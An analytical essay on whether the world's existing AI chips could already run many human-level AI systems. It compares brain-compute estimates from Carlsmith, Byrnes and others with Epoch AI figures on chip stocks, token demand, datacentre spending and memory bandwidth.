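Large computers often spend much of their time waiting for data, and the brain invests a lot of its energy and volume in axons. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, therefore proposed measuring both in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. This unit comes from a test in which a computer builds a large random network of points and links (called edges) and searches through it, and the score is the number of links it follows per second. In the brain, neurons are the points and synapses are the links, so a spike through a synapse counts as one traversal:

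*1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS*

Sequoia, the best supercomputer on this test in 2015, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS. The brain was thus between one and about 30 times as fast. Grace estimated that matching the brain's communication would cost $4,700 to $170,000 per hour, and expected the price to fall to $100 per hour in seven to fourteen years.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* calls the measure a "relatively independent complement" to estimates of computation, but converting it into FLOP/s removes much of that independence. Eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP for every link they followed, and applying that ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Like Carlsmith's main estimate, this calculation starts from the number of spikes through synapses. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike, while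 AI Impacts in effect allows 500 to 600, a figure that reflects the design of the eight supercomputers. Christiano pointed out that older processors did less computation per unit of communication than current ones. Repeating the conversion with newer machines could therefore raise the estimate without any new finding about the brain.

Christiano compared the brain with NVIDIA's V100 chip, which performs 10^14 FLOP/s. He estimated that the brain moves about 10^9 bytes per second over long distances and 10^11 between nearby neurons. The V100 can exchange 3 × 10^11 bytes per second with other chips and 10^12 with its own memory. If evolution optimized the brain about as well for computation as for communication, the brain should also compute no faster than the chip, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Comparing memory instead gives a much higher estimate. If each synapse stores about one byte,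 matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which by the same reasoning suggests 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

### The estimates side by side

The last column of the table divides the 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, by each estimate.

| Method | FLOP/s for one brain | Brains the chips could run |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes through synapses, 1 to 100 FLOP each | 10^13 to 10^17 | 150,000 to 1.5 billion |
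| Seven-layer network for every neuron | 2 × 10^21 | 7 or 8 |
| Moravec's retina, scaled up | 10^12 to 10^15 | 15 million to 15 billion |
| Networks that predict retinal spikes, scaled up | 10^16 to 10^20 | 150 to 1.5 million |
| Image recognition | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | 50,000 to 1.5 billion |
| Speech recognition and translation (Drexler) | 10^12 to 10^13 | 1.5 billion to 15 billion |
| Energy limit, one FLOP per erased bit | At most 7 × 10^21 | At least 2 |
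| Energy limit, one FLOP per ATP molecule | At most 2 × 10^20 | At least 75 |
| Communication, compared with a V100 | At most 10^14 | At least 150 million |
| Communication, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 50,000 to 1.5 million |

The estimates don't cluster around 10^15. Several ranges include it, but they are so wide that some overlap is almost inevitable, and others lie entirely above or below it. Some estimates also share inputs, so an error in the usual synapse count or average firing rate would skew both the main estimate and the supercomputer comparison in the same direction. The energy estimate isn't entirely independent either, because Carlsmith's firing rates are based largely on how much firing the brain's energy supply can support.

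The comparisons with image and speech programs are the most independent of the main estimate, because they start from what a program can do and use the brain only for scaling. They also have the least evidence for their most important number, the share of the brain that does the same job as the program. Together, the methods make a requirement of 10^22 or more look unlikely, but they do little to narrow the range below that.

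### Carlsmith's overall judgement

Weighing all of this, Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, with under a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He gave more detailed probabilities only for the brain-like design with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, because probabilities for programs in general would depend on how efficient the best possible algorithms are. The units in this design may have internal structure, and he assumed that the hardware skips multiplications by zero.

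For this design, his probabilities add up to a 75 per cent chance that 10^17 FLOP/s is enough, compared with 45 per cent for 10^15. He gave 15 per cent to figures below 10^13, which would be enough only if everything, including learning and dendrites, needed little compute. He gave 20 per cent to the range from 10^17 to 10^21, although he saw little positive evidence for it. His reasons included the large networks needed to imitate single neurons, the possibility that synapses need updating at every time-step, and the number of experts who would probably choose a figure in that range. He kept 5 per cent for figures above 10^21 in case the energy arguments, or the experts confident in them, are mistaken.

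Given these probabilities, there is a substantial chance that the overhang is much smaller than the usual comparison of one chip with one brain implies. The design has a 25 per cent chance of needing more than 10^17 FLOP/s, in which case the chips delivered by late 2025 could run fewer than 150,000 copies of it.

When Sandberg wrote in 2016, AI Impacts had collected several published estimates with a median of 10^18, a thousand times Carlsmith's central figure. Work since 2020, such as Spieler and colleagues' smaller networks for single neurons, has changed the highest and lowest estimates more than the middle ones. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) notes that published estimates still differ by several orders of magnitude. It repeats the energy calculation with 10 watts, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10^21 bits per second. Its minimum is 10^12 bits per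 second, which counts only the state changes of 10^11 neurons each firing ten times per second and assumes the rest of the computation is reversible.

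## How much AI computing hardware exists

Premise 2 also depends on the world's supply of AI chips, which is much less uncertain than the brain estimate because researchers can add up what chipmakers sell.

### Counting the chips

Chipmakers don't consistently disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from their revenue. For NVIDIA, it splits each quarter's revenue among the chip models on sale, mostly using the company's remarks to investors, and then uses each model's price to estimate how many were sold. It excludes gaming GPUs. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, also covers Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. To add up different chips, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed at 8 bits by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

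Most of the database's 90 per cent confidence intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for NVIDIA and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium. It doesn't subtract retired chips, but this probably makes little difference, because chips last several years and most of the stock is recent.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total AI chip sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as a year earlier. That replaces the figure of roughly 15 million for late 2025. Some of these chips were not yet installed. About 16 million were running at the end of the year if a chip takes three months to bring into service, and about 12 million if it takes six.

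The total for late 2026 has to be estimated from growth rates. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts average growth since 2022 at about 3.3 times per year. Growth has since slowed to 2.6 times in the most recent year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, the stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would grow to 52 million by the end of 2026. An estimate based on sales is similar. If the stock tripled in 2025, buyers added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024, which suggests another 33 million in 2026 and a total of 53 million.

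About 50 million H100-equivalents is therefore a reasonable estimate for the end of 2026, though it is an extrapolation. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that more than 60 very large sites accounted for about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute. As a rough check, this implies a total of about 44 million, but some of the sites were still under construction.

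### From chips to brains

The table divides the stock by four values of F, the rate of computation that is enough for one brain, counting each H100-equivalent as 10^15 FLOP/s. The last column shows how many people working 40 hours a week would work the same total hours as those brains. This is 4.2 times the number of brains, because a computer can run all 168 hours of the week.

| F, in FLOP/s | Brains, end of 2025 (20 million chips) | Brains, end of 2026 (about 50 million) | Equivalent full-time workers, end of 2026 |
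|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 billion | 5 billion | 21 billion |
| 10^15 | 20 million | 50 million | 210 million |
| 10^17 | 200,000 | 500,000 | 2.1 million |
| 10^21 | 20 | 50 | 210 |

If the 10^13 estimate of the brain's computation is right, the chips could do several times the work of the entire human labour force of 3.5 to 4 billion people. At 10^15, they could supply about twice the working hours of all the knowledge workers in the United States. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) cites a figure of around 100 million for those workers. At 10^21, the chips could replace the staff of one medium-sized company. Matching each brain would then take a million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as the AI company Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025.

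Premise 2, that existing chips supply many times F, therefore clearly holds at the two lower values. It still holds at 10^17, although half a million brains would be a small workforce for a country. At 10^21, the chips supply only a few dozen times F, so the premise holds only if that counts as "many". Carlsmith's probabilities for a brain-like design imply a 25 per cent chance that F is above 10^17, so the premise is probable but far from certain.

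Better data on chip sales would hardly change this, because the stock estimate might be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, whereas Carlsmith's main range for F spans a factor of 10,000. Even growing 2.6 times per year, the stock would take nearly ten years to grow by a factor as large as that range.

#### Precision and realistic speeds

The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, which doubles every number of brains in the table, and Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be enough for synapses. But chips rarely reach their rated speed. Epoch AI compared its calculations with tests of a large language model on NVIDIA chips and found that the chips achieved about 65 per cent of their peak when arithmetic was the limit. They do worse when waiting for data from memory. Together, the two corrections raise the table's figures by 30 per cent. If only 60 to 80 per cent of the chips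 are installed and running, as at the end of 2025, the result is between 0.8 and 1.04 times the original figure. The table is therefore about right for 8-bit arithmetic and too high by roughly a factor of two for 16-bit work.

The choice of precision will matter more as newer chips spread. NVIDIA's Rubin is almost nine times as fast as an H100 at 8 bits but only four times as fast at 16, so counting it as nine H100s overstates its 16-bit speed more than twofold. The effect on the total is still small, because Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

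### Demand for what the chips produce

Even if the world already has enough chips for 50 million brains, companies are spending heavily on more because customers are paying for today's AI systems, which take a lot of computation to use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares growth in demand for this computation with growth in supply. It measures both in tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes.

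For supply, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6. These were NVIDIA's leading chips at the end of 2025, when the 3.4 million in existence provided about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights and was the most capable model that anyone could download. A model first reads the whole request, then writes its answer one token at a time. For each stage, Epoch AI calculated the time needed for arithmetic and for moving data. It also assumed that the chips could start processing the next requests while waiting for data, and that a small model would draft tokens for the large one to check.

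In theory, the chips could generate 36 billion tokens per second in response to 8,000-token requests. Epoch AI lowered this estimate to 20 billion after adjusting its calculation to match 111 real test runs of a closely related model. The estimate falls to 6 billion for requests of 25,000 tokens and 500 million for requests of 128,000. The longest requests are typical of AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing software and have to refer to a lot of text.

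Demand is harder to measure. Google said it was handling 1.2 billion tokens per second, and the research firm Exponential View put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. *'Today, the token economy is emerging'* (Hale, 2026) reported that China alone was using 140 trillion per day, or 1.6 billion per second. Google's figure very likely includes the tokens its models read as well as those they write. If one token in nine is written, as with requests of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, Google's models write only about 130 million tokens per second.

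Epoch AI concluded that the chips could have served all current AI use worldwide with a model like Kimi K2.6, at least for short and medium requests. But the number of tokens that Google and other providers handle has been growing about tenfold per year, while the capacity to produce them has been growing 3.4-fold. The ratio of demand to supply therefore roughly triples each year, so even a tenfold surplus would disappear in about two years.

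Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens would be needed if programmers everywhere used AI as heavily as those at the companies that use it most. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or around a million written tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million tokens from Kimi K2.6. At these rates, the about 14 million programmers worldwide who use AI daily would need between 200 million and 4 billion written tokens per second. The top of this range is eight times what the chips could produce for the longest requests.

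These comparisons are rough. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models generating the tokens are, and if much of the growth comes from small models, computation is growing more slowly than token counts. Supply may also be growing faster than Epoch AI first calculated. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 while 8-bit computing power grew by a factor of 2.6. Even the larger figure is less than half the growth in tokens.

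Prices and company behaviour suggest that the shortage had already begun by the spring of 2026. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30 per cent that year, according to Epoch AI. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic's subscribers began to use up their limits faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI started to close its video generator, Sora, while use of its coding assistant surged. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models, so that they go to the most valuable work while everyone else uses smaller models that keep improving.

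### The datacentre build-out

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, puts the cost of a large AI datacentre at about $41 billion per gigawatt of power it can draw. About two-thirds of that goes on computing equipment and the rest on buildings and power supply. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, estimates that companies will complete 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032. Together with work on later projects, this would cost about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 per cent of GDP per year. None of the American investment booms in canals, railways, electricity, highways or telecommunications was as large relative to the economy.

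Five American technology companies (Amazon, Google's owner Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2020, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects the total to pass $800 billion in 2026. Their investment would then exceed the cash their businesses generate for the first time, so they increasingly rely on leases and borrowed money. The AI developers that rent much of this hardware are also spending more. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reported that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

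Even this build-out matters less than the uncertainty in F. NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 Rubin chips per 100 megawatts implies that 183 gigawatts could power about 73 million of them. At 16-bit precision, those chips would have the computing power of roughly 290 million H100s, about six times the stock at the end of 2026. If F were 10^17 instead of 10^15, the number of brains the hardware could match would fall by a factor of 100.

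The spending also doesn't prove that there will be enough demand. Li and Bye estimate that the hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could run enough copies of today's best models to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If only a fifth of that computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion per year. The leading developers' revenues would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if they kept growing fivefold per year, as they have recently. Li and Bye therefore take the possibility of a glut seriously.

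### Enough to exist and enough to serve everyone

The shortage and the building boom may look like evidence that existing hardware is insufficient for human-level AI. But they concern how much hardware it takes to serve everyone who wants to use AI, which is a different quantity from the hardware that one human-level system needs to run:

*chips to run one system = F ÷ speed of one chip*

*chips to serve everyone = F × number of systems in use at once ÷ speed of one chip*

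If F is 10^15 and everything else in the overhang argument holds, one H100 can run a human-level system. Giving each of the 100 million American knowledge workers their own system during office hours would take 100 million H100s, about twice the world's stock. Giving one to each of the world's roughly 8 billion people at all times would take 160 times the stock. The world could therefore be severely short of chips for serving customers even though it has millions of times the hardware needed to run one system.

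Companies could build many new datacentres even if human-level AI needed none. If human-level AI arrived, they would probably build faster, because its services would be worth more than those of today's models. The build-out also isn't evidence that existing chips are enough for human-level AI, because companies would build for today's customers either way.

However, serving customers accounts for only part of the demand. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training new models, according to Epoch AI. This matters for premise 4 because it shows that a leading developer wants far more hardware to create AI systems than it would need to run a few copies of them.

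### How much of the stock could change jobs

AI Impacts' definition of an overhang counts only hardware that people can divert to the new system. Most chips are already in use, and their owners are not always the people who would develop human-level AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI compute had gone to the United States and 10 per cent to China.

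Epoch AI estimates how much the leading developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned the chips.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
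| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 to 51 per cent of the chips then running. The rest were used for other work, such as selecting the posts and advertisements people see, generating images, running smaller developers' models, and research in biology and robotics. If one of the five developers created a human-level system, it could first switch its own chips to running that system. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 would have run about 1.7 million copies, less than a tenth of the 20 million in the table. To run them, OpenAI would have had to stop serving its customers and halt its other research.

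To get more, the developer would have to rent chips from other companies, and a recent deal shows this is possible on a large scale. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a datacentre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI) had built for itself, along with part of a second site. Epoch AI reports a price of up to $15 billion per year, or at most $50,000 per H100-equivalent per year.

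At that price, the number of chips a developer could profitably divert also depends on F. If F is 10^15, a human-level system would cost at most $50,000 a year and could work more than four times a full-time employee's hours, so its developer could outbid most current users of the chips, at least until the added demand raised the price. If F is 10^17, the system would cost up to $5 million a year, and only unusually valuable work would justify taking chips from other uses. If F is 10^21, it would cost up to $50 billion a year, as much as OpenAI planned to spend on all its compute in 2026.

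## Memory, data movement and the cost of running a model

Premise 3 of the overhang argument is that existing chips could use their speed on a human-level program. This depends on how much data a chip can store and on its bandwidth, the rate at which it can move that data. Carlsmith assumed enough memory and bandwidth, though he noted in his report for Open Philanthropy that arithmetic is often not the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling.

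### The sums for an H100

The H100 datasheet from NVIDIA lists 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, which the chip can read at 3.35 terabytes (TB), or 3,350 GB, per second. Suppose that a program models the brain synapse by synapse and stores each weight in one byte (8 bits), the precision that Carlsmith guessed would be adequate. His count of synapses then determines how much memory the program needs:

*10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 1 byte = 100 to 1,000 TB*

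*100 to 1,000 TB ÷ 80 GB per chip = 1,250 to 12,500 chips*

Reading the weights takes fewer chips, because the program needs a weight only when a spike arrives. If there are 10^14 synapses and each receives one spike per second:

*10^14 spikes through synapses per second × 1 byte = 100 TB per second*

*100 TB per second ÷ 3.35 TB per second per chip ≈ 30 chips*

The arithmetic needs the fewest chips. At one FLOP per spike, it comes to 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of what one H100 can do. At Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP per spike, ten chips would be enough. Such a network would therefore fill the memory of 1,250 chips while using, at one FLOP per spike, less than a ten-thousandth of their arithmetic capacity.

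One byte per synapse may be too little. A program that stores only the connections that exist also has to record where each one leads, and an address for one of 10^11 neurons takes 37 bits, or about five bytes. Weights and addresses together would need about six times as much memory and bandwidth as the weights alone. According to Open Philanthropy, Eugene Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 TB he needed for the synaptic weights in a large brain simulation, so his program used extra arithmetic to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time-step instead of storing it.

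A program's speed also depends on the order in which it reads its data. John Hennessy, a computer architect, pointed out in a 2026 lecture at Stanford that the high-bandwidth memory used by AI chips delivers large amounts of data quickly but doesn't shorten the delay before each delivery starts. He concluded that programs must almost never need data that the chip has not predicted. Spikes are hard to predict, but a program could store all of a neuron's outgoing weights side by side and read them together when the neuron fires. The figure of 30 chips is based on an arrangement like this.

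If a network is spread over 1,250 chips, the chips also have to send spikes to each other. In the worst case, every synapse of a neuron is on a different chip, so each spike needs a separate five-byte message for every synapse. Each chip would then send 400 GB per second and receive another 400 GB. That total of 800 GB per second is just within the 900 GB per second that NVIDIA gives for the H100's fastest links. Those links only join chips within a server or a small group of servers, so the program would have to keep strongly connected neurons close together, as the brain mostly does.

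These requirements don't create a need for new datacentres, because even 12,500 chips are a small part of a large site. But they reduce the number of systems that the world's chips could run. If all of the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents had the H100's ratio of memory to speed, and every brain needed its own 100 TB, the chips could hold about 40,000 brains.

### Dense work, sparse work and shared weights

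NVIDIA designed the H100 mainly for dense work. A dense multiplication uses every number in a grid, including any zeros, and the chip can fetch a block of numbers once and use each one many times. In sparse work, most of the numbers are zero. A program can do less arithmetic by skipping the zeros, but it then has to find the scattered numbers that remain.

The brain's connections are sparse, and most of its synapses are idle at any given moment. A grid of every possible connection between 10^11 neurons would have 10^22 entries, of which at most one in ten million would contain a synapse. The H100 has a faster mode for sparse grids, but it requires zeros in a regular pattern, two in every four neighbouring numbers. A program with irregular, brain-like connections might therefore be unable to use the chip's matrix circuits. Without them, the chip's peak 16-bit speed is 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, according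 to Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist. That would still be enough for one FLOP at each of 10^14 spikes per second, so the bottleneck would be reading the weights.

Today's language models have a similar problem, and their developers have found a way around much of it. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a dense model with 1.6 trillion weights, stored in one byte each on 20 H100s. To produce one token, the chips must read every weight and use it in one multiplication and one addition. At the speeds on NVIDIA's datasheet, the reading takes 24 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.08, so the chips' arithmetic circuits would be busy for about 0.3 per cent of the time.

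A single user can't avoid the delay by asking for many tokens at once, because the model needs each token to work out the next. But if many people use the model at the same time, the chips can read each parameter once and apply it to everyone's request, which is called batching. By the datasheet's figures, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading at about 300 simultaneous requests. The post uses a rounder figure of 1,000 and calculates that a service would need at least 144,000 customers if each used it for ten minutes a day. Someone running the same model alone at a reasonable speed might pay 1,000 times as much per token.

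Batching works because every copy of the model has the same weights. If copies learned separately, as people do, their weights would soon differ, and each copy's weights would have to be stored and read separately. Developers can reduce the extra storage and reading by sharing most of the weights and storing a small set of changes for each copy, but that limits how much a copy can learn.

Identical copies of a sparse, brain-like network would gain less from batching. Suppose that 1,000 copies of a network with 10^14 synapses run together, and that each synapse in each copy receives one spike per second. In any given millisecond, only one copy on average needs a particular weight. The copies could share storage, but each would still need about 100 TB of reads per second. The table shows the effect for a network of this size, treating the world's stock as 50 million H100s.

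| What limits the number of copies | H100s per copy | Copies the world could run |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.1 | 500 million |
| Reading weights, with identical copies sharing storage | 30 | 1.7 million |
| Storing weights, with every copy learning separately | 1,250 | 40,000 |

In a comment on *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell estimated that 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 instances of one shared brain-sized network, using about a kilowatt each. This works out to one GPU per brain, but only for a large group of copies that batch well. A single copy would still need most of the 1,000 GPUs to store it.

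### Human-level AI on a gaming card

All these calculations assume that the program stores a number for every synapse. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks it won't need to. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), he gave a 75 per cent chance that a gaming PC with one NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card could run a human-level system at human speed. By human-level he meant as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He also allowed about three years for people to make the program more efficient once they knew how to write it. The card performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, has 24 GB of memory and reads about 1 TB per second.

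Byrnes based his estimate of the arithmetic on Carlsmith's count of spikes, mostly choosing values at the low end. He preferred 10^14 synapses to 10^15, partly because many neurons have far fewer synapses than the large pyramidal cells of the cortex, and thought 0.1 spikes per second a better guess than 1. He allowed one FLOP per spike, citing a model in which dendrites do little more than simple logic. This gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Byrnes then suggested that a program using the brain's learning methods directly, without simulating neurons, might need 100 times less computation, though he said he was giving no justification for this factor.

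He expects a saving for the same reason an ordinary emulator of the 6502 processor is much faster than a transistor-by-transistor simulation. In 2025 he added his own example, the Super Nintendo, a games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A near-perfect emulator struggled to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, while less accurate ones had run well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

Byrnes's estimate of memory is further from the usual view. He guessed that GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, could fit into 100 GB with little loss of quality and still contain 100 times as much as any person knows about subjects such as vocabulary, celebrities and insects. A person's knowledge of these subjects would then take up about 1 GB. If this kind of knowledge occupies a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex stores about 10 GB. As a check, he calculated that a person who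 permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also store about 10 GB.

Ten gigabytes spread across 10^14 synapses is less than a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes's explanation is that synapses calculate as well as store information, so the brain may need 1,000 synapses to use one bit in 1,000 different calculations. In the visual cortex, hundreds of thousands of small patches each have to learn to detect edges in their own part of the visual field. A program can learn to detect edges once and use the same weights across the whole visual field.

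If the system's knowledge fits in 10 GB, the card can read all of it 100 times per second. Byrnes thought this was probably plenty, since people don't seem to search their whole memory for every thought. For example, someone may not notice that a painting resembles an old drawing until a friend mentions the drawing, which suggests that most memories stay inactive until something triggers them.

In June 2024 Byrnes published two corrections. The first took account of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text alone might take 3 GB or substantially more, and raised his limit for the brain from 10 GB to 100 GB. The second was that he had confused the information a brain has stored with the capacity it needs for learning. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of unlikely ideas in case evidence for one of them builds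 up. He kept his 75 per cent because he had already allowed for errors of this size and expected learning to matter for fewer than 1 per cent of spikes.

The first correction weakens the headline claim more than he acknowledged. A system with 100 GB of knowledge would not fit on one gaming card. It would need five, or two H100s. Even if a single RTX 4090 could hold that much data, it would take a tenth of a second to read it. But 100 GB is an upper limit, and two H100s are still very little hardware.

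### Objections to Byrnes's estimate

One commenter accepted the figure of 10^14 spikes through synapses per second but argued that a gaming card could not process them. The card reaches full speed only on dense matrices. Storing the brain's connections in dense matrices would need about ten entries for every real synapse, most of them zeros, and updating every entry 100 times per second would take 10^17 FLOP/s. Reading only the weights that a spike needs would avoid the zeros but require the bandwidth of 100 cards.

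Byrnes had assumed that a program could store the same knowledge in far less space. The commenter replied that compact storage usually requires more computation. For example, a small neural network can represent a three-dimensional scene, but computing a single point uses all its parameters. A large lookup table takes up more space but finds the point in a few steps. On this view, the brain uses so many synapses because they reduce the computation needed each time it thinks.

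Byrnes answered by comparing the brain with GPT-3. If a tenth of the cortex handles language and concepts, and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, his figure of 10^14 FLOP/s implies about 3 × 10^12 FLOP per thought. He put one run of GPT-3, including the backward pass used in learning, at 3 × 10^11 FLOP, a tenth as much. He concluded that the brain's bulky storage wasn't saving it any computation. But at 2 FLOP per parameter, GPT-3 needs 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP for the forward pass alone and about 10^12 with the backward pass, so the difference is closer to threefold, which is too small to mean much when the length of a thought is a guess. The commenter also thought that the two used about the same amount of computation, and added that the brain learns language from perhaps 100 times less data.

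Another commenter objected that Byrnes was "essentially assuming the conclusion", because his memory estimate treats a 2022 language model as if it already contained everything needed for human-level language. How much capacity that takes is the hardest part of the question. The objection seems right to me only if the estimate is meant as a firm limit. The comparison is reasonable as a guess about stored facts, but it doesn't measure the skill of using them.

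A computer engineer in the same discussion kept one byte per synapse and arrived at 68 TB for 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each. About 960 chips with 80 GB of memory each would hold this. The engineer put their price at $24 million, or perhaps $50 million with the rest of the machine, and pointed out that AI companies could easily afford it. On this estimate, existing hardware is enough for one system, even if a gaming card is not.

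Other estimates of the computation were also higher than Byrnes's. The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, argued for the equivalent of 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, which comes to 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^14 synapses. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast from 108 people was that a system that matches people would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after the first such system was demonstrated.

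Byrnes and his critics are partly estimating different things. The higher figures mostly describe programs that copy the brain's connections, while his describes an efficient program that nobody has written. Byrnes listed ways he might be badly wrong, and thought the most likely was that researchers would miss an important principle of how the brain works and make up for it with scale. His estimate therefore shows how little hardware might be enough, but gives no strong reason to expect the first human-level system to need so little.

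### What existing models need

Language models offer a check that doesn't depend on counting synapses. Running one takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, one for the multiplication and one for the addition. Only active parameters count because many recent models have separate groups of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of these groups for each token.

Kimi K2.6, the open-weight model in Epoch AI's study of supply and demand, uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, according to its developer, Moonshot AI. At 50 tokens per second, a realistic speed for one user:

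*2 FLOP × 3.2 × 10^10 active parameters × 50 tokens per second = 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s*

That is about a third of the bottom of Carlsmith's range, a three-hundredth of 10^15 and a thirty-thousandth of 10^17. The model also produces text faster than people speak. At the pace of speech, roughly three or four tokens per second, it would need only about 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

The calculation leaves out the text the model processes before it answers. For a request of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, the model processes 9,000 tokens in about 20 seconds, which raises the average to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Long requests add more arithmetic because the model compares each new token with earlier ones.

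The table compares the model with the brain-like network of 10^14 synapses, at one byte per weight. Each figure is the number of H100s one copy would need if nothing else limited it.

| Resource | Brain-like network | Kimi K2.6 at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| Reading weights | 30 | 0.5 |
| Storing weights | 1,250 | 13 |

Memory is the tightest limit in both cases, but thousands of users can share one stored copy of Kimi K2.6. Experts make batching harder because each expert handles only some of the requests. A commenter on *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI* quoted a 2023 report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI often processed more than 4,000 requests together, but each expert received only about 500 of them.

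Each conversation also needs its own memory. To avoid recalculating everything for each new token, the chips store intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in that conversation. Epoch AI's estimates for GB200 and GB300 chips imply that, at 50 tokens per second for each user, one chip could serve about 120 people with requests of 8,000 tokens, but only about three agents with requests of 128,000. Dividing the chip's FLOP/s by the FLOP/s needed to run the model would suggest far more than three.

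### What the models can do at this cost

The best language models can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to settle for decades. Downloadable models are some months behind. The leading companies don't publish parameter counts, but a model with ten times as many active parameters as Kimi K2.6 would need only 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s to write 50 tokens per second.

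For the hardest problems, developers often run many agents at once, and a fair comparison should count them all. A thousand copies of Kimi K2.6 writing at that speed would use about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, more than Carlsmith's central figure for one brain. But such a team may do in days what would take one person years, so its total rate isn't an estimate of what matching one person requires.

The models still do some things worse than people. Their weights normally stay fixed after training, so what they learn on a job lasts only if someone saves it as notes or trains them again. Byrnes considers continuous learning essential for human-level AI. Models also need far more examples than people do to learn a language, and they are less reliable at controlling a body in unfamiliar surroundings. In 2023 Byrnes thought people's main advantage was working out how to do things they didn't yet know how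 to do. Recent results in mathematics have narrowed that gap, at least where a computer can check the answer.

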